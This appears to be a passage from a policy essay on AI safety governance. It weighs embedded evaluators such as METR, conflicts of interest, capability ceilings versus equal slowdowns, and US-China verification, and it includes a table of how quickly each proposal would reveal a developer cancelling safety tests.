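Some of these conflicts already exist. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is in a better position because it doesn't need a developer's fees to survive. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it can stay only with the developer's permission. Small teams are another weakness. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

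Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since a law requiring the tests and audits Anthropic already carries out would burden its competitors more. This is a reason for lawmakers to consult other people about the details, but it doesn't show that the tests are useless. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself became harder to defend in November, when Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, while leaving states free to go further and companies liable for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports with paperwork unless somebody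 has the power to reject bad reports.

The form of a limit affects who benefits from it. If every developer has to slow down by the same amount, the company in fourth place stays fourth. A ceiling on capability helps those behind, because the leader has to stop there while the others catch up. For the same reason, China might find a ceiling easier to accept than an equal slowdown, though a leader that expected to lose its advantage would be more tempted to cheat.

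Cheating abroad would be the hardest to detect. American evaluators do not work inside Chinese companies, nor do Chinese evaluators work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Each government could watch the other's data centres by satellite and buy the other's products, but it might miss a model trained for internal use on rented chips in a third country. An agreement would need inspections that neither government has shown any sign of wanting.

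### Which proposals would reveal a rollback in time

The United States could object to the Krasnoyarsk radar long before it worked because it took years to build, but an AI company can cancel a safety test in an afternoon. When a lead of around six and a half months is at stake, a warning that arrives three months after the cancellation leaves rivals little time to respond.

| Proposal | What it could reveal | When others would find out |
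|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and chip counts | A breach of a limit on computing power | During construction of a large site |
| Published share of computing power spent on safety | Resources moving away from safety work | At the next publication |
| Embedded evaluators who may publish freely | Shortened tests, missing monitoring, broken promises | Within days or months, depending on when they may report |
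| White House Accord audits | Controls that do not work | When the company or its auditor chooses to publish |
| US-China incident channel | An accident that one government decides to report | After the accident |
| Capability limit based on perplexity | A model approaching the limit | During training, if developers share results |

Only embedded evaluators are likely to see a company loosen its testing before the effects reach customers. But they currently report too slowly. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report in October and November. A delay of two or three months is reasonable for a careful study of a difficult question, but far too long for a simple fact, such as a company's decision to stop monitoring a training run.

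Arms treaties required countries to report certain changes quickly and let inspectors check the reports later. An AI developer could likewise tell its evaluators whenever it decided to weaken a safeguard. The evaluators could announce the decision before it took effect and complete their full assessment later. Neither Anthropic's arrangement with METR nor the White House Accord is publicly known to require such notice. Giving notice would reveal few trade secrets, since rivals need to know only that a test has been dropped, not how the model passed it.
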